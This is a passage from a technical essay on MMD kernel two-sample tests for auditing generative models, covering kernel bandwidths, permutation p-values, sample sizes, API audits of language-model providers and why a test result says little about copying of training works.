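Someone who reads only the scores would have the same trouble. The shift moved KID and its audio counterpart by 9 to 29 standard deviations of the noise between unaltered samples, while a rotation matched exactly to the shift moved them by less than one.

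More data helps the Gaussian kernel detect the exactly matched rotation. The table gives the number of runs in which each test detected it on Inception features of CIFAR-10. The larger sample sizes had fewer runs in total.

| Items per side | Gaussian, median bandwidth | Cubic (KID) | Gaussian, narrow | MMDAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 2,500 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
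| 5,000 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 10,000 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 20,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not run |

For the cubic kernel, five runs at 20,000 are too few to say whether its power has begun to rise.

These changes are artificial, and a real generator could differ from its reference in all these ways at once. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski ran no tests on CLIP embeddings, so their counts don't carry over directly to Mukherjee and Chang's art study. But the counts do show that the meaning of an MMD result of no difference can depend heavily on the kernel, the encoder and the sample size.

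### Narrow bandwidths, the ℓ1 kernel and MMDAgg

The narrow kernel in the table sets σ² to 0.05 times the median squared distance, which makes σ a little under a quarter of the median distance. In music and audio, with 780 a side, it detected the rotation in all 20 runs in each of the three spaces and still detected every shift. When σ² was reduced further, to 0.01 times the median squared distance, the test detected the shift in at most 4 of 20 runs, because only the very closest pairs then score above zero and there are few of them.

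On image features, the best single Gaussian bandwidth detected the slightly stronger, unmatched rotation in only 26 of 50 runs. A kernel that decays exponentially with the ℓ1 distance detected it in 20 of 20 runs, while the same formula with the Euclidean distance detected it in 5 of 20. The ℓ1 distance adds the absolute differences between coordinates, whereas the Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. The advantage disappeared when the features were first reduced to their 64 main directions of variation, so it depends on the original coordinates. One plausible reason is that Inception features are never negative and about 2% of them are exactly zero, according to Bińkowski and colleagues, and a rotation destroys that pattern by mixing the coordinates.

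An auditor rarely knows in advance which kernel will suit the data. MMDAgg (Schrab et al., 2023) runs the test with Gaussian and Laplace kernels at different bandwidths and calibrates them together to keep the overall false alarm rate at the chosen level. In Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's trials on unaltered samples, it gave 13 false alarms in 260 runs, or 5%. It detected the rotation in at least 18 of 20 runs in every space. On CIFAR-10, most of these detections came from the Laplace kernels, since a version with only Gaussian kernels detected the rotation in 5 of 20 runs.

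MMDAgg takes about sixteen times as long to compute as a test with a single kernel. With 10,000 images in each sample, it took 1,414 seconds on one processor, while the median-bandwidth test took 90. That is hardly an obstacle for an auditor who needs one p-value, but the time adds up when comparing dozens of models.

### Missing kinds of work

MMDAgg can also miss cases where a generator leaves out part of what its reference contains. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski sorted each collection into ten clusters and deleted half of the largest cluster from one sample. Both default kernels detected the loss, but only because the deletion moved the mean. After a correction for that movement, the median-bandwidth kernel detected the loss in at most 4 of 50 runs in music and audio. MMDAgg's result depended on the encoder: it detected the loss in 50 of 50 runs in one audio space and 0 of 20 in the other.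 When they deleted half of whichever cluster moved the mean least, no kernel or combination of kernels detected the loss in more than 7 of 50 runs in any space.

In the opposite failure, the generator covers every cluster but makes the works within each one too similar. They simulated this by pulling every point towards the centre of its cluster. The median-bandwidth kernel, the narrow kernel and MMDAgg detected the change in nearly every run. The cubic kernel detected it in at most 2 of 20 runs when the points moved a tenth of the way to the centre.

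Repeated items can also make the more sensitive tests reject. When about 8 to 10% of one sample duplicated other items in that sample, and nothing else had changed, the narrow kernel and MMDAgg rejected in every run. An auditor who uses them should therefore check whether the prompts made the model repeat itself before drawing any other conclusion from a rejection.

### Why high dimension lowers the power

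Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) had predicted much of this from theory in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. The true squared MMD may shrink as the dimension grows, and the error in estimating it can then be too large for the test to detect a difference. They set out to correct a belief that kernel tests are immune to dimension, which was based on the true result that this error shrinks like 1/√n in any number of dimensions, where n is the sample size.

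They also argued that some earlier simulations had made the problem easier as the dimension rose. If one of two Gaussian distributions is shifted by 1 in every coordinate, each new coordinate adds evidence that they differ. Shifting it by 1 in a single coordinate keeps the difficulty constant, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. With the divergence held constant, power fell with dimension at every bandwidth they tried. The median heuristic did best for Gaussian data that differed only by a shift, while wider bandwidths did better for Laplace data with a Laplace kernel. A narrow bandwidth therefore doesn't always help, and it worked for rotations because of the kind of difference involved.

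Zhu and Shao (2019) proved in *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* that when the dimension is high and the samples are small or moderate, tests with Gaussian and Laplace kernels respond mainly to differences in the means and variances of the coordinates. In the same setting, a test on plain ℓ1 distances responds to any difference in the distributions of single coordinates. In low dimension the ranking reverses, because a Gaussian kernel can detect a change in how coordinates vary together even when each coordinate's own distribution stays the same, and the plain ℓ1 test can't.

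An MMD test needs larger samples to detect differences in higher moments. In *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022), Yan and Zhang show that, under their assumptions, the test can detect differences only in the first two moments when the sample size grows more slowly than p^1.5, where p is the dimension, and only in the first four when it grows more slowly than p^3.5. These are growth rates, so an auditor can't use them to calculate the sample size needed for a particular dimension, such as p = 2,048.

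In practice, the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine whether the median-bandwidth kernel detects the rotation. When Radzikowski and Modrzejewski reduced Inception features to 16 directions, the kernel still detected it in only 4 of 20 runs. With a music encoder whose embeddings vary in about as few directions, the kernel detected it in every run.

### Learning the kernel from the data

Another solution is to use the data to choose the kernel. In Gretton's slides, the chosen kernel maximises the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, which comes close to maximising power for large samples. In a comparison of real handwritten digits with generated ones, a Gaussian kernel with the best single bandwidth had a power of 0.57 at the 0.01 significance level, while a kernel with a separately tuned weight for each pixel had a power of 1.00.

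The auditor normally has to choose the kernel on one part of the data and test on another, because a kernel tuned to the test data would find differences in pure noise. Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021), in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, point out that the usual procedure discards the first part once the kernel is chosen. Their test uses that part to learn a function, then compares the function's average between the two samples in the second part. It matches or beats the MMD on the problems they tried. Splitting still leaves less data for the test, which matters when the auditor has only a few hundred outputs, and newer methods try to avoid it. English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, use a statistic that is not an MMD and combine many noise scales without a split. They report power equal to or above that of the leading kernel tests.

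Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) compared statistics from several families in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* and found that none was consistently best. In their view, the MMD suits smooth differences between distributions but can miss subtle or local ones. A handful of copied works among thousands of new ones would be a local difference.

### The witness function

A squared MMD of 1.13 says nothing about where two samples differ. For that, the auditor can compute the witness function, which at any point t is the average similarity of t to one sample minus its average similarity to the other:

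f(t) = (1/m) Σ k(xᵢ, t) − (1/n) Σ k(yⱼ, t).

Up to a scale factor, this is the smooth function whose difference in average value between the two samples defines the MMD. In the four-point example, it is 0.80 at 0, 0.73 at 1, zero at the midpoint 2, −0.73 at 3 and −0.80 at 4. It averages 0.76 on X and −0.76 on Y, and the difference, 1.53, is the squared MMD with self-pairs included.

Gretton and colleagues plotted the witness function for Gaussian and Laplace densities with equal means and variances. It is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between. With the cubic kernel, the witness function would be flat.

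For an audit, x can stand for the outputs and y for the reference works. Outputs with high values then belong to kinds of work that the model produces too often compared with the reference. In *Localizing Global Discrepancies*, a particle physics paper, Dorigo (2026) stresses that an ordinary event can contribute to the discrepancy because too many similar ones occurred, while a single strange event may contribute little.

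Dorigo models a sample in which a share ε comes from an unknown source and the rest from the reference distribution. The sample's mean embedding then differs from the reference's by ε times the difference between the unknown source's and the reference's. The witness therefore shrinks in proportion to ε, and the squared MMD in proportion to ε². With ε at 2%, the squared MMD is 0.04% of what it would be if every item came from the unknown source. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski saw a similar effect when they displaced 2% of the points in a sample of folk tunes. No kernel they tried detected the change in more than 2 of 20 runs.

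The witness is a poor way to find individual copies, however. Suppose both samples have n items and one output exactly copies a reference work. At their shared embedding, the output adds 1/n to the witness and the original subtracts 1/n, so the two cancel. The remaining value depends on how common similar works are in each sample, so an auditor who inspected only the outputs with the highest values could miss the copy.

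## The permutation test and the number of samples it needs

A squared MMD of 1.13 means little until the auditor knows what values chance alone would produce. Theory gives an answer for large samples, but Wei, Jalali and Sutherland (2025), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics*, point out that it depends on a series of numbers that are often hard to find. Auditors therefore usually run a permutation test, which works out the effect of chance from the samples themselves:

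1. Compute the squared MMD between the output sample and the reference sample.
2. Pool all the embeddings and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the squared MMD between the two groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 R times, and count the number of shuffles, b, that score at least as high as the original.
5. Report p = (b + 1)/(R + 1).

In the four-point example, where the samples are {0, 1} and {3, 4}, there are only three ways to split the pool into two pairs. The original split scores 1.13. Pairing 0 with 4 and 1 with 3 gives −0.48, and pairing 0 with 3 and 1 with 4 gives −0.65. The original split scores highest of the three, so the p-value is 1/3. This is far from significant, even though the two samples don't overlap.

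### Why the p-value is exact

If the null hypothesis is true and all four points are independent draws from one source, the labels "output" and "reference" are unrelated to the values. Given the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, the auditor was equally likely to collect any of the three splits, so the probability that she collected the highest-scoring one is 1/3. Such samples are called exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the labels doesn't change their joint distribution.

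If we shuffle the data at random R times, the original score is equally likely to take any rank among the R + 1 scores under the null hypothesis. Mukherjee and Chang use 500 shuffles and a level of 0.01. To get a p-value of 0.01 or less, the original score has to rank in the top 5 of 501, which happens by chance 0.998% of the time.

This argument holds for any encoder, kernel or number of dimensions, and for ten works as well as ten thousand. A bad encoder makes the test miss differences but doesn't add false alarms. The median heuristic doesn't add them either, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the median distance in the pool.

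The "+1" counts the original arrangement as one of the shuffles. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show what happens without it. Many programs report b/R, which is a good estimate of how often chance would beat the original score. But an estimate can come out too low, and the null hypothesis then gets rejected too often. With R shuffles and level α, the true false alarm rate is

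(⌊Rα⌋ + 1)/(R + 1),

where ⌊Rα⌋ is Rα rounded down. With 20 shuffles and a level of 0.05, this is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 500 shuffles and a level of 0.01, it is 1.2%, which hardly matters for a single test. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) reaches the same correction by adding the unshuffled arrangement to the list of shuffles.

Random shuffles also add noise. If testing every possible split would give a p-value of 0.01, then 500 shuffles will produce about five that score higher than the original split, but it could easily be two or eight, for a p-value of 0.006 or 0.018. Two experts with the same data and different random seeds could therefore disagree about significance. Running more shuffles solves this with little extra computation, because Mukherjee and Chang's software can compute the table of similarities once, after which each shuffle only adds up its entries in a different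 order.

### The smallest p-value a sample can give

With n works in each sample, there are C(2n, n) ways to choose which n of the 2n works go in the first group. Swapping the two groups leaves the MMD unchanged, so only half of these splits are distinct. Even if the original split has a larger MMD than every other split, a test that checks all of them can't give a p-value below 2/C(2n, n).

| Works in each sample | Distinct splits | Smallest p-value |
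|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 462 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 1,716 | 0.0006 |

At the 0.01 level, then, the test can't reject with fewer than five works a side, no matter how different they are. (With random shuffles it could do so by luck, if the shuffles happened to repeat the original split unusually rarely. At four a side and 500 shuffles, this happens in fewer than two runs in a thousand.)

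Samples of unequal size are less restricted, because swapping groups of different sizes gives a new split. Three outputs and twenty reference works allow 1,771 splits, so the p-value could in principle be as low as 0.0006.

For larger samples, the number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. With 500 shuffles, it can't be below 1/501, or about 0.002. Mukherjee and Chang report exactly this value for most of their 90 comparisons between sources of art, across three encoders. It means that hardly any shuffle beat the original score, but the true p-value could be one in a thousand or one in a billion, so these p-values can't be used to rank models or styles.

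### The reported sample sizes

Mukherjee and Chang call their test sample-efficient and report how many works per side it took to reach 95% power at the 0.01 level. Handwritten digits took 5 to 6. Patent abstracts from chemistry and electricity took 7, and the closest pair of patent fields took 15. Comparing human paintings with Stable Diffusion's pictures took 6 in most styles and 7 in the rest, while comparing them with Latent Diffusion's pictures took 6 to 10.

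Many of these numbers are as low as they can be with this test. With five samples on each side, 500 random shuffles will repeat the original split about four times on average, and each repeat counts as a tie. The p-value is below 0.01 only if there are four repeats or fewer, so even if the original split always scored highest, the test would reject in only about 64% of runs. With six on each side, repeats are rarer, and the test would reject in more than 99% of runs under the same assumption.

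Their results for the digits 0 and 7 follow this pattern. With the Gaussian kernel, the test rejected in 68% of 100 trials with five samples per side and in 98% with six. Most of that increase probably comes from the larger number of available splits rather than from the extra samples themselves. A linear kernel reached 86% with five per side, which is more than the calculation allows. Rounding errors that put some repeats just below the original score, or a slightly looser cut-off, could explain this. The calculation also casts doubt on whether five samples per side are enough for 95% power.

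Six samples a side is therefore the smallest size at which a test of this design can work, and the digits and most of the art needed no more. This is good evidence that those differences were very large, but it doesn't show that six works are enough for other models or encoders. Mukherjee and Chang's robustness checks needed more when they pooled all ten styles, with 13 to 16 works a side for Latent Diffusion, depending on which setting they varied.

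### How the required sample grows as the difference shrinks

For smaller differences, the sample has to outgrow the noise. Wei and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a version of the estimator that is almost identical to the one used here. With n works a side, it has the form

variance = A/n + B/(n(n − 1)).

A depends on the difference between the two distributions and is zero when they are the same. B depends on how spread out they are, as measured by the kernel. Under the null hypothesis only the term containing B remains, so the typical size of a chance result shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The cut-off that a result must exceed shrinks at the same rate, so we can write it as c/n.

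When the samples are large and the distributions differ, Wei and colleagues approximate the power as

power ≈ Φ(√n · MMD²/s − c/(√n · s)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the square root of A. The power is 50% when the two terms cancel, which happens at n = c/MMD². Halving the squared MMD therefore doubles the number of works needed.

Suppose an auditor runs a pilot with 50 works a side, and 1% of the shuffles score above 0.04. Then c is 50 × 0.04 = 2. If the true squared MMD is 0.02, she needs 2/0.02 = 100 works a side for a power of 50%. A power of 95% requires the expression inside Φ to reach 1.645, which takes about 223 works a side if s is 0.1. If the difference keeps the same form but is weaker, so that the squared MMD is 0.005, the MMD itself is halved. Since s shrinks in proportion to the MMD, it falls to 0.05, and she needs about 891 works a side, four times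 as many.

So for a given kernel, encoder and type of difference, n × MMD² should stay roughly constant at 95% power. The patent results provide a rough check, although their samples are far too small for the approximation to be reliable. Chemistry against electricity gives 7 × 0.72 = 5.0, and the closest pair gives 15 × 0.37 = 5.6. The third pair has a squared MMD of 0.45, so it should need about 12 abstracts in each sample. Mukherjee and Chang report that it took between 8 and 15.

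With the same constant, detecting a squared MMD of 0.1 would take about 50 works a side, and 0.01 would take about 530. The reported value of 0.027 between Impressionism and Realism would take about 200, but this figure is only a guide because nobody has shown that the constant for patents also holds for paintings. The number needed also depends on the kind of difference. Some of the rotations described earlier went undetected even with thousands of images.

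### Unequal samples

An auditor can often get many more reference works than outputs, or the reverse. The permutation test remains exact with unequal samples as long as every shuffle keeps the original group sizes. Wei and colleagues show that the smaller sample mainly determines the size of the noise, so enlarging only the other sample has limited benefit. Under the null hypothesis, the typical chance result is proportional to 1/m + 1/n, where m and n are the two sample sizes. This sum is 0.02 with 100 works on each side. Raising one side to 1,000 reduces it to 0.011, and an unlimited supply on that side would reduce it only to 0.01, the same as 200 works on each side.

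*Model Equality Testing* also found in practice that, with one source's sample fixed at 250 answers, its tests became only slightly more powerful when the other sample grew from 250 to 10,000.

Discarding works from the larger sample to make the sizes equal still wastes data. Wei and colleagues developed their theory partly because the usual methods for choosing a kernel assume samples of equal size, and researchers had been discarding data to meet that assumption.

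### Audits of language models through an API

The kernel test has had its longest practical trial in audits that check whether a company runs the language model it advertises. The auditor sends prompts and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), a channel for programs. She can usually get as many answers as she wants, and in laboratory trials she knows which model produced them, so these studies give a better idea of the test's power than most.

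The 2024 paper *Model Equality Testing* sent 25 prompts to each source and collected 250 answers, an average of 10 per prompt. Its kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token, so it needs no encoder. At the 0.05 level, the test's median power was 77.4% against watermarked models and models with compressed weights.

Power varied widely around that median. For Llama-3 8B, a small open model, the test detected compression to 4 bits per weight in 93% of trials and compression to 8 bits in 79%. For Gemma-2 9B, with the same number of answers, it detected them in 12% and 6%, barely above the false alarm rate. Larger samples made up for some difficult conditions. When the test had to compare characters instead of tokens, its power for Llama-3 8B fell to 38% for 4-bit and 30% for 8-bit compression, but with 1,250 answers instead of 250, it rose to 100%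 and 96%.

In summer 2024, the same test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services and cost less than a dollar per audit. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power on smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. It also found that the MMD between two instances of the same model could be quite large, even at a reputable provider.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*AgentProv*, 2026) compare models' actions instead of their text. They offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to send an email, and record which one it picks. The table shows how often the test distinguished two models at the 0.05 level, across all 630 pairs of 36 models.

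| Prompts | 5 answers each | 10 answers each | 25 answers each | 50 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 67% | 93% | 97% |
| 10 | 60% | 92% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 66% | 94% | 99.8% | 100% |

Power depends on how the answers are spread across prompts as well as on their total number. A hundred answers gave 66% power when spread over 20 prompts and 92% when spread over 10, because this kernel only compares answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues settled on 20 prompts with 50 answers each, or 1,000 queries per service.

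They also tested the case where a company serves the real model for some requests and a cheaper one for the rest. With GPT-4o-mini standing in for GPT-4o, the test still rejected when 40% of the answers were genuine, but not at 50%, where the squared distance had fallen from 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. When half the answers are genuine, the difference between the distributions is halved, so the squared distance falls to a quarter, apart from noise.

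Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how a valid rejection can mislead. They added a hidden instruction before the auditor's prompt in five models, without changing the weights. The token-matching test rejected for three of the five when the instruction was a single blank space, and for four when it was a customer-service script of about 50 tokens. They count these as false positives because the model was the right one. But the null hypothesis was that the answers have the same distribution, and the instruction probably changed that distribution. An auditor of copying has the same problem if a hidden instruction, a filter or a sampling setting changes the outputs, because the test can then reject correctly for a reason other than copying.

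### Outputs and works that come in groups

The test is exact only if the shuffles are fair, and the most common way to make them unfair is to treat related works as independent. Suppose the grocer takes two loaves from each bakery and weighs each loaf fifty times. She has 200 readings of only four loaves. No two loaves weigh exactly the same, so the readings from Alder and Birch will differ even if the recipe is identical, and shuffling the 200 readings will make that difference look enormous.

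The four-point example shows this if we replace each point with fifty copies. Shuffling the 200 items individually gives the lowest possible p-value, 1/501, for all three ways of pairing up the four values, so the test would reject every time under the null hypothesis. Shuffling the four groups as blocks restores the valid p-value, which is never below 1/3.

Outputs come in such groups when an auditor collects many outputs from each of several prompts. Reference works do too if they include fifty paintings by the same artist or ten versions of the same press photograph. The simplest remedy is to keep one output per prompt and one work per artist. Otherwise, the auditor can shuffle whole groups, but the smallest possible p-value then depends on the number of groups rather than the number of works.

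In API audits, both sources answer the same prompts, so Wang and colleagues shuffle the labels only among answers to the same prompt. This is rarely possible in an audit of copying, because the reference works were not answers to prompts. If an auditor used a single prompt for all outputs, the draws would be independent, but the result would apply only to that prompt.

Near-duplicates cause the same problem on a smaller scale. As described earlier, tests with the more sensitive kernels rejected every time when 8 to 10% of the items in a sample were repeats. Removing duplicates helps if the auditor applies the same rule to both samples, since cleaning only the reference sample would itself create a difference between them.

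### Preprocessing that uses the labels

Any step before the shuffling that treats outputs and reference works differently can produce a gap between the two samples that the shuffles don't reproduce. Examples include fitting UMAP separately to each sample (a mistake Mukherjee and Chang avoid), rescaling each sample by its own average and spread, and tuning the kernel to separate the two samples and then testing on the same works.

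The auditor can make such a step safe by repeating it inside every shuffle. If she tunes the kernel for the original split, she tunes it again for each shuffled split, so that tuning can raise the shuffled statistics just as it can raise the original one. This takes a lot of computing, but she doesn't have to set aside part of the data for tuning.

### Many tests

Each test at the 0.01 level has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If someone tests ten artistic styles and none differs, the chance of at least one significant result is up to about 10%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. *Model Equality Testing* applied this correction when it tested the same service with three sets of prompts, requiring a p-value below 0.01/3 on at least one set.

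Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more shuffles. For 90 comparisons at an overall level of 0.01, each p-value would have to be below 0.00011, but 500 shuffles can't produce a value below 0.002. Mukherjee and Chang would need about 9,000 shuffles per comparison to apply the correction. Their broad conclusion hardly depends on it, since they found 90 rejections in 90 comparisons and chance alone would produce about one. But a litigant who picks a single comparison from a large set needs the correction.

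Leaving out the "+1" is most harmful here. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. If no gene has any effect, about 30 will still get a p-value of exactly zero, which no multiple-testing correction can raise.

Sometimes an auditor can run several tests without correcting for multiple testing. *Model Equality Testing* compared each service with versions of the model at two numerical precisions, because it was unclear which one the company should have used, and flagged the service only if both tests rejected. If either version is correct, the chance of a false alarm is at most the significance level. An auditor who is unsure which of two reference samples is appropriate could use the same rule, though it would reduce power somewhat.

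### Stopping when the result is significant

Testing after every batch of outputs and stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 raises the false alarm rate, because each test is another chance for a false positive. An auditor who pays for each output has an incentive to do this. For an ordinary test of an average, five evenly spaced looks at the 0.05 level raise the false alarm rate to about 14%. With no limit on the number of looks, the test will eventually give a significant result even if there is no real difference. An opponent in court can instead stop collecting outputs while the result is still not significant.

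The simple solution is to fix the number of outputs in advance, or to plan a few looks and divide the level among them. There are also sequential tests, which allow the auditor to look as often as she likes. One type works like a bet. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and draws one output x and one reference work y at a time. From the earlier pairs she computes the witness function f, which is high where outputs have been more common than reference works. She then multiplies her capital by

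1 + λ(f(x) − f(y)),

where λ is a stake small enough to keep the capital above zero. Under the null hypothesis, x and y are interchangeable, so the bet is fair and she can't expect to gain. The probability that a fair game ever turns 1 into 100 is at most 1 in 100. She can therefore reject at the 0.01 level as soon as her capital reaches 100, without having planned when to stop. In return, such a test usually needs more works than a single test at a well-chosen sample size.

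### Paired pictures and p-values near 1

Works can also be related across the two samples, and then the test rejects too rarely. Mukherjee and Chang's check on damaged files is an example. They added noise or a watermark to each of 200 images of a digit and compared the damaged versions with the clean originals. They ran 48 tests, covering three digits, two types of damage and eight levels of severity. The p-value was 1.00 in 45 of them, and the lowest was 0.85. They read this as confirmation that the method gives no false positives, even with severe damage.

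When the null hypothesis is true, a valid test gives p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about half below 0.5. The 48 tests reuse the same images and so are not independent, but that can't explain why almost all of their p-values are near 1.

The pairing does explain it. Every clean image has a near-twin in the other sample, with a similarity of almost 1. If W is the average similarity between different images, the average within each sample is W. The average across the samples is slightly higher, at W + (1 − W)/n, because n of the n² pairs are twins. The squared MMD is then

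2W − 2(W + (1 − W)/n) = −2(1 − W)/n.

With the median bandwidth, W is about 0.61, which gives −0.0039 for n = 200. Mukherjee and Chang report values of about −0.004 for nearly every digit and level of damage. They attribute the negative sign to random variation in the estimator, but random variation would have produced positive values as well.

When the test shuffles the labels, about half of the twin pairs land in the same group. This raises the similarity within the groups, so almost every shuffle scores higher than the original and the p-value goes to 1. The test can detect damage only when its effect is large enough to outweigh this one. In paintings, heavy noise was enough, with p-values below 0.01 in all three styles, but the watermarks described earlier never were. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether a watermark would affect an ordinary audit, in which the two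 samples contain different works.

A fairer check would watermark half of the paintings and compare them with the other half. Alternatively, the auditor could keep the pairs and, in each shuffle, toss a coin for every painting to decide which of its two versions is labelled clean. Each shuffle then puts the two versions in different groups, as the original arrangement does, so the p-value is exact again.

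Twins can also occur in a real audit if the reference sample includes works that the model has reproduced. A clearly negative estimate with a p-value close to 1 is therefore a reason to search for works that appear in both samples.

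## What a rejection or a non-rejection says about copying

An auditor can have a random sample of the training corpus, a good encoder, a characteristic kernel and plenty of works in both samples, and still learn nothing about copying. The table shows what such an auditor would find for four hypothetical models trained on a corpus of 100,000 works. The average similarity between two different works in the corpus, κ, is 0.6, about what the median bandwidth gives.

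| What the model does | Squared MMD from the corpus | Test result | Outputs that are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new works with the same distribution as the corpus | practically 0 | no rejection | 0% |
| Replays the whole corpus, each work equally often | 0 | no rejection | 100% |
| Replays the same ten works over and over | about 0.04 | rejection | 100% |
| Makes new works in a style of its own | say 0.125 | rejection | 0% |

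The 0.04 comes from the average squared MMD between a corpus and s works picked from it at random, which is (1 − κ)/s. Mukherjee and Chang report the 0.125 for Stable Diffusion against human art with all styles pooled.

The test rejects for two of the models and not for the other two. In each pair, one model copies nothing and the other copies everything. The test compares how common each kind of work is in the two samples, whereas copying concerns where a particular output came from. A model that copies evenly leaves those frequencies unchanged.

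Comparison with held-out works does not detect a model that replays its whole corpus either, as Meehan and colleagues' example showed. *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection* (Bai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such a model with a classifier that has memorized its training examples, which can be detected because it gets held-out examples wrong.

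The test is more likely to reject a model that replays a small part of its corpus than one that replays a large part. In the patent experiments, it reached 95% power when the squared MMD times the number of works in each sample was about 5. If that rule of thumb carries over, the auditor needs about 125 works per sample to reject the model that replays ten favourites, and about 12,500 to reject one that replays 1,000. With only a few hundred outputs, she would usually fail to reject the second model, even though every output is a copy.

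Repeats among the outputs can help her, but only with the right kernel. In Radzikowski and Modrzejewski's runs with 8 to 10% repeats, the narrow kernel and MMDAgg always rejected, while the median-bandwidth kernel rejected in at most 6 of 50. A sample of 780 random draws from 4,000 works contains about 9% repeats, so the narrow kernel and MMDAgg would probably reject a model that replayed 4,000 works, and the median-bandwidth kernel probably would not.

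A model that copies can also satisfy both parts of Mukherjee and Chang's argument, because its outputs can be statistically distinct from human art and still hard for people to tell apart from it. For example, a model could be trained on equal numbers of Art Nouveau pictures and ukiyo-e prints and output only exact copies of the prints. Mukherjee and Chang put the squared MMD between those two traditions at 0.859. Since half the corpus is ukiyo-e, the squared MMD between the outputs and the corpus would be a quarter of that, about 0.21, and around two dozen pictures in each sample would be enough for the test to reject. People would also take every output for human art, since each one is an exact copy of a human-made print.

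A rejection against a true sample of the training corpus is strong evidence that the outputs are not a uniform random draw from the corpus. This is evidence against a "mere regurgitator" in the strictest sense, but few people who worry about copying have such a model in mind.

### How much copying fits a given MMD

Mukherjee and Chang's mixture formula, shortened here to Q = (1 − ε)N + εP with N for the new works and P for the training corpus, makes it possible to calculate how far copying lowers the MMD. Mean embeddings mix in the same proportions as the distributions, so the mean embedding of Q differs from that of P by (1 − ε) times the difference between N and P. It follows that

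MMD(Q, P) = (1 − ε) MMD(N, P).

If 2% of the outputs are copies drawn evenly from the corpus, and the new works alone have a squared MMD of 0.125 from the corpus, the squared MMD for all the outputs is 0.98² × 0.125, or about 0.120. This drop of about 0.005 is a calculation rather than a measurement. Mukherjee and Chang give a 95% interval of 0.121 to 0.133 for their estimate of 0.125, which is more than twice as wide as the drop.

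A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the auditor still could not work out the copy rate, because she never observes the new works separately from the copies. A squared MMD of 0.125 could mean no copying, or it could mean that half the outputs are copies and the other half come from a source with a squared MMD of 0.5, since 0.5² × 0.5 = 0.125. A value of 0.5 is plausible, since Mukherjee and Chang found 0.545 between Monet's water lilies and imitations by FLUX, an image model from 2024.

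The formula does set an upper limit on ε. With a Gaussian kernel the squared MMD can't exceed 2, so (1 − ε)² × 2 must be at least 0.125, which gives ε ≤ 75%. This bound is very weak, and it no longer holds if the model copies some works more often than others.

### Rare copies of a few favourite works

Now suppose that a model's new works match the corpus perfectly and that its copies all come from a small set of works, C. The output distribution is Q = (1 − ε)P + εC. This has the same form as Dorigo's sample with a small share from an unknown source, so

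MMD²(Q, P) = ε² MMD²(C, P).

The required sample size therefore grows as 1/ε², and halving the copy rate makes the auditor collect four times as many works.

Searching for individual copies takes far fewer outputs, provided the auditor has the corpus and a method that reliably recognises copies. The probability that k outputs contain no copy is (1 − ε)^k, which drops to 5% at about k = 3/ε. The next table compares the two approaches for a set C of ten typical works. It uses κ = 0.6 and the patent rule of thumb, so its numbers for the MMD test are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

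| Copy rate | Works a side for the MMD test | Outputs for a search to find one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 5 |
| 10% | 12,500 | 29 |
| 2% | about 310,000 | 149 |
| 0.1% | about 125 million | 2,995 |

Both figures are for 95% power. A search that recognises only half of all copies needs about twice as many outputs, which hardly changes the comparison. A narrower kernel would reduce the number of outputs the MMD test needs, because it responds more strongly to repeats. But even after a rejection, the auditor would not know which outputs were copies, whereas from the search she gets an output and the matching training example to show a judge.

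### Copies whose originals are in the reference sample

Copies can also act like the paired pictures described earlier and push the MMD below the value that chance would give. Suppose the reference sample contains m training works and each copied output reproduces one of them, picked at random. A copy then matches any given reference work with probability 1/m, and when it does, their similarity is 1 instead of κ. This raises the average similarity across the two samples by ε(1 − κ)/m. Two outputs may also copy the same work, which raises the average similarity within the output sample by ε²(1 − κ)/m. The formula for the squared MMD subtracts the cross-sample average twice, so the expected value falls by

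(2ε − ε²)(1 − κ)/m.

With 780 reference works, 10% copies and κ = 0.6, this derivation gives a fall of about 0.0001, so this kind of copying makes a rejection less likely.

Radzikowski and Modrzejewski replaced 1, 5 or 10% of one sample with copies of works from the other and compared the resulting statistic with its usual variation between independent samples. The table gives the average change, in standard deviations, for two audio encoders and one encoder of notated music, and the total number of MMDAgg rejections across all three.

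| Copies injected | Narrow kernel | Median bandwidth | MMDAgg rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.6 to −0.9 | +0.1 to −0.3 | 2 of 60 |
| 5% | −3.3 to −3.8 | −0.3 to −0.7 | 1 of 60 |
| 10% | −6.3 to −8.0 | −0.7 to −0.9 | 0 of 60 |

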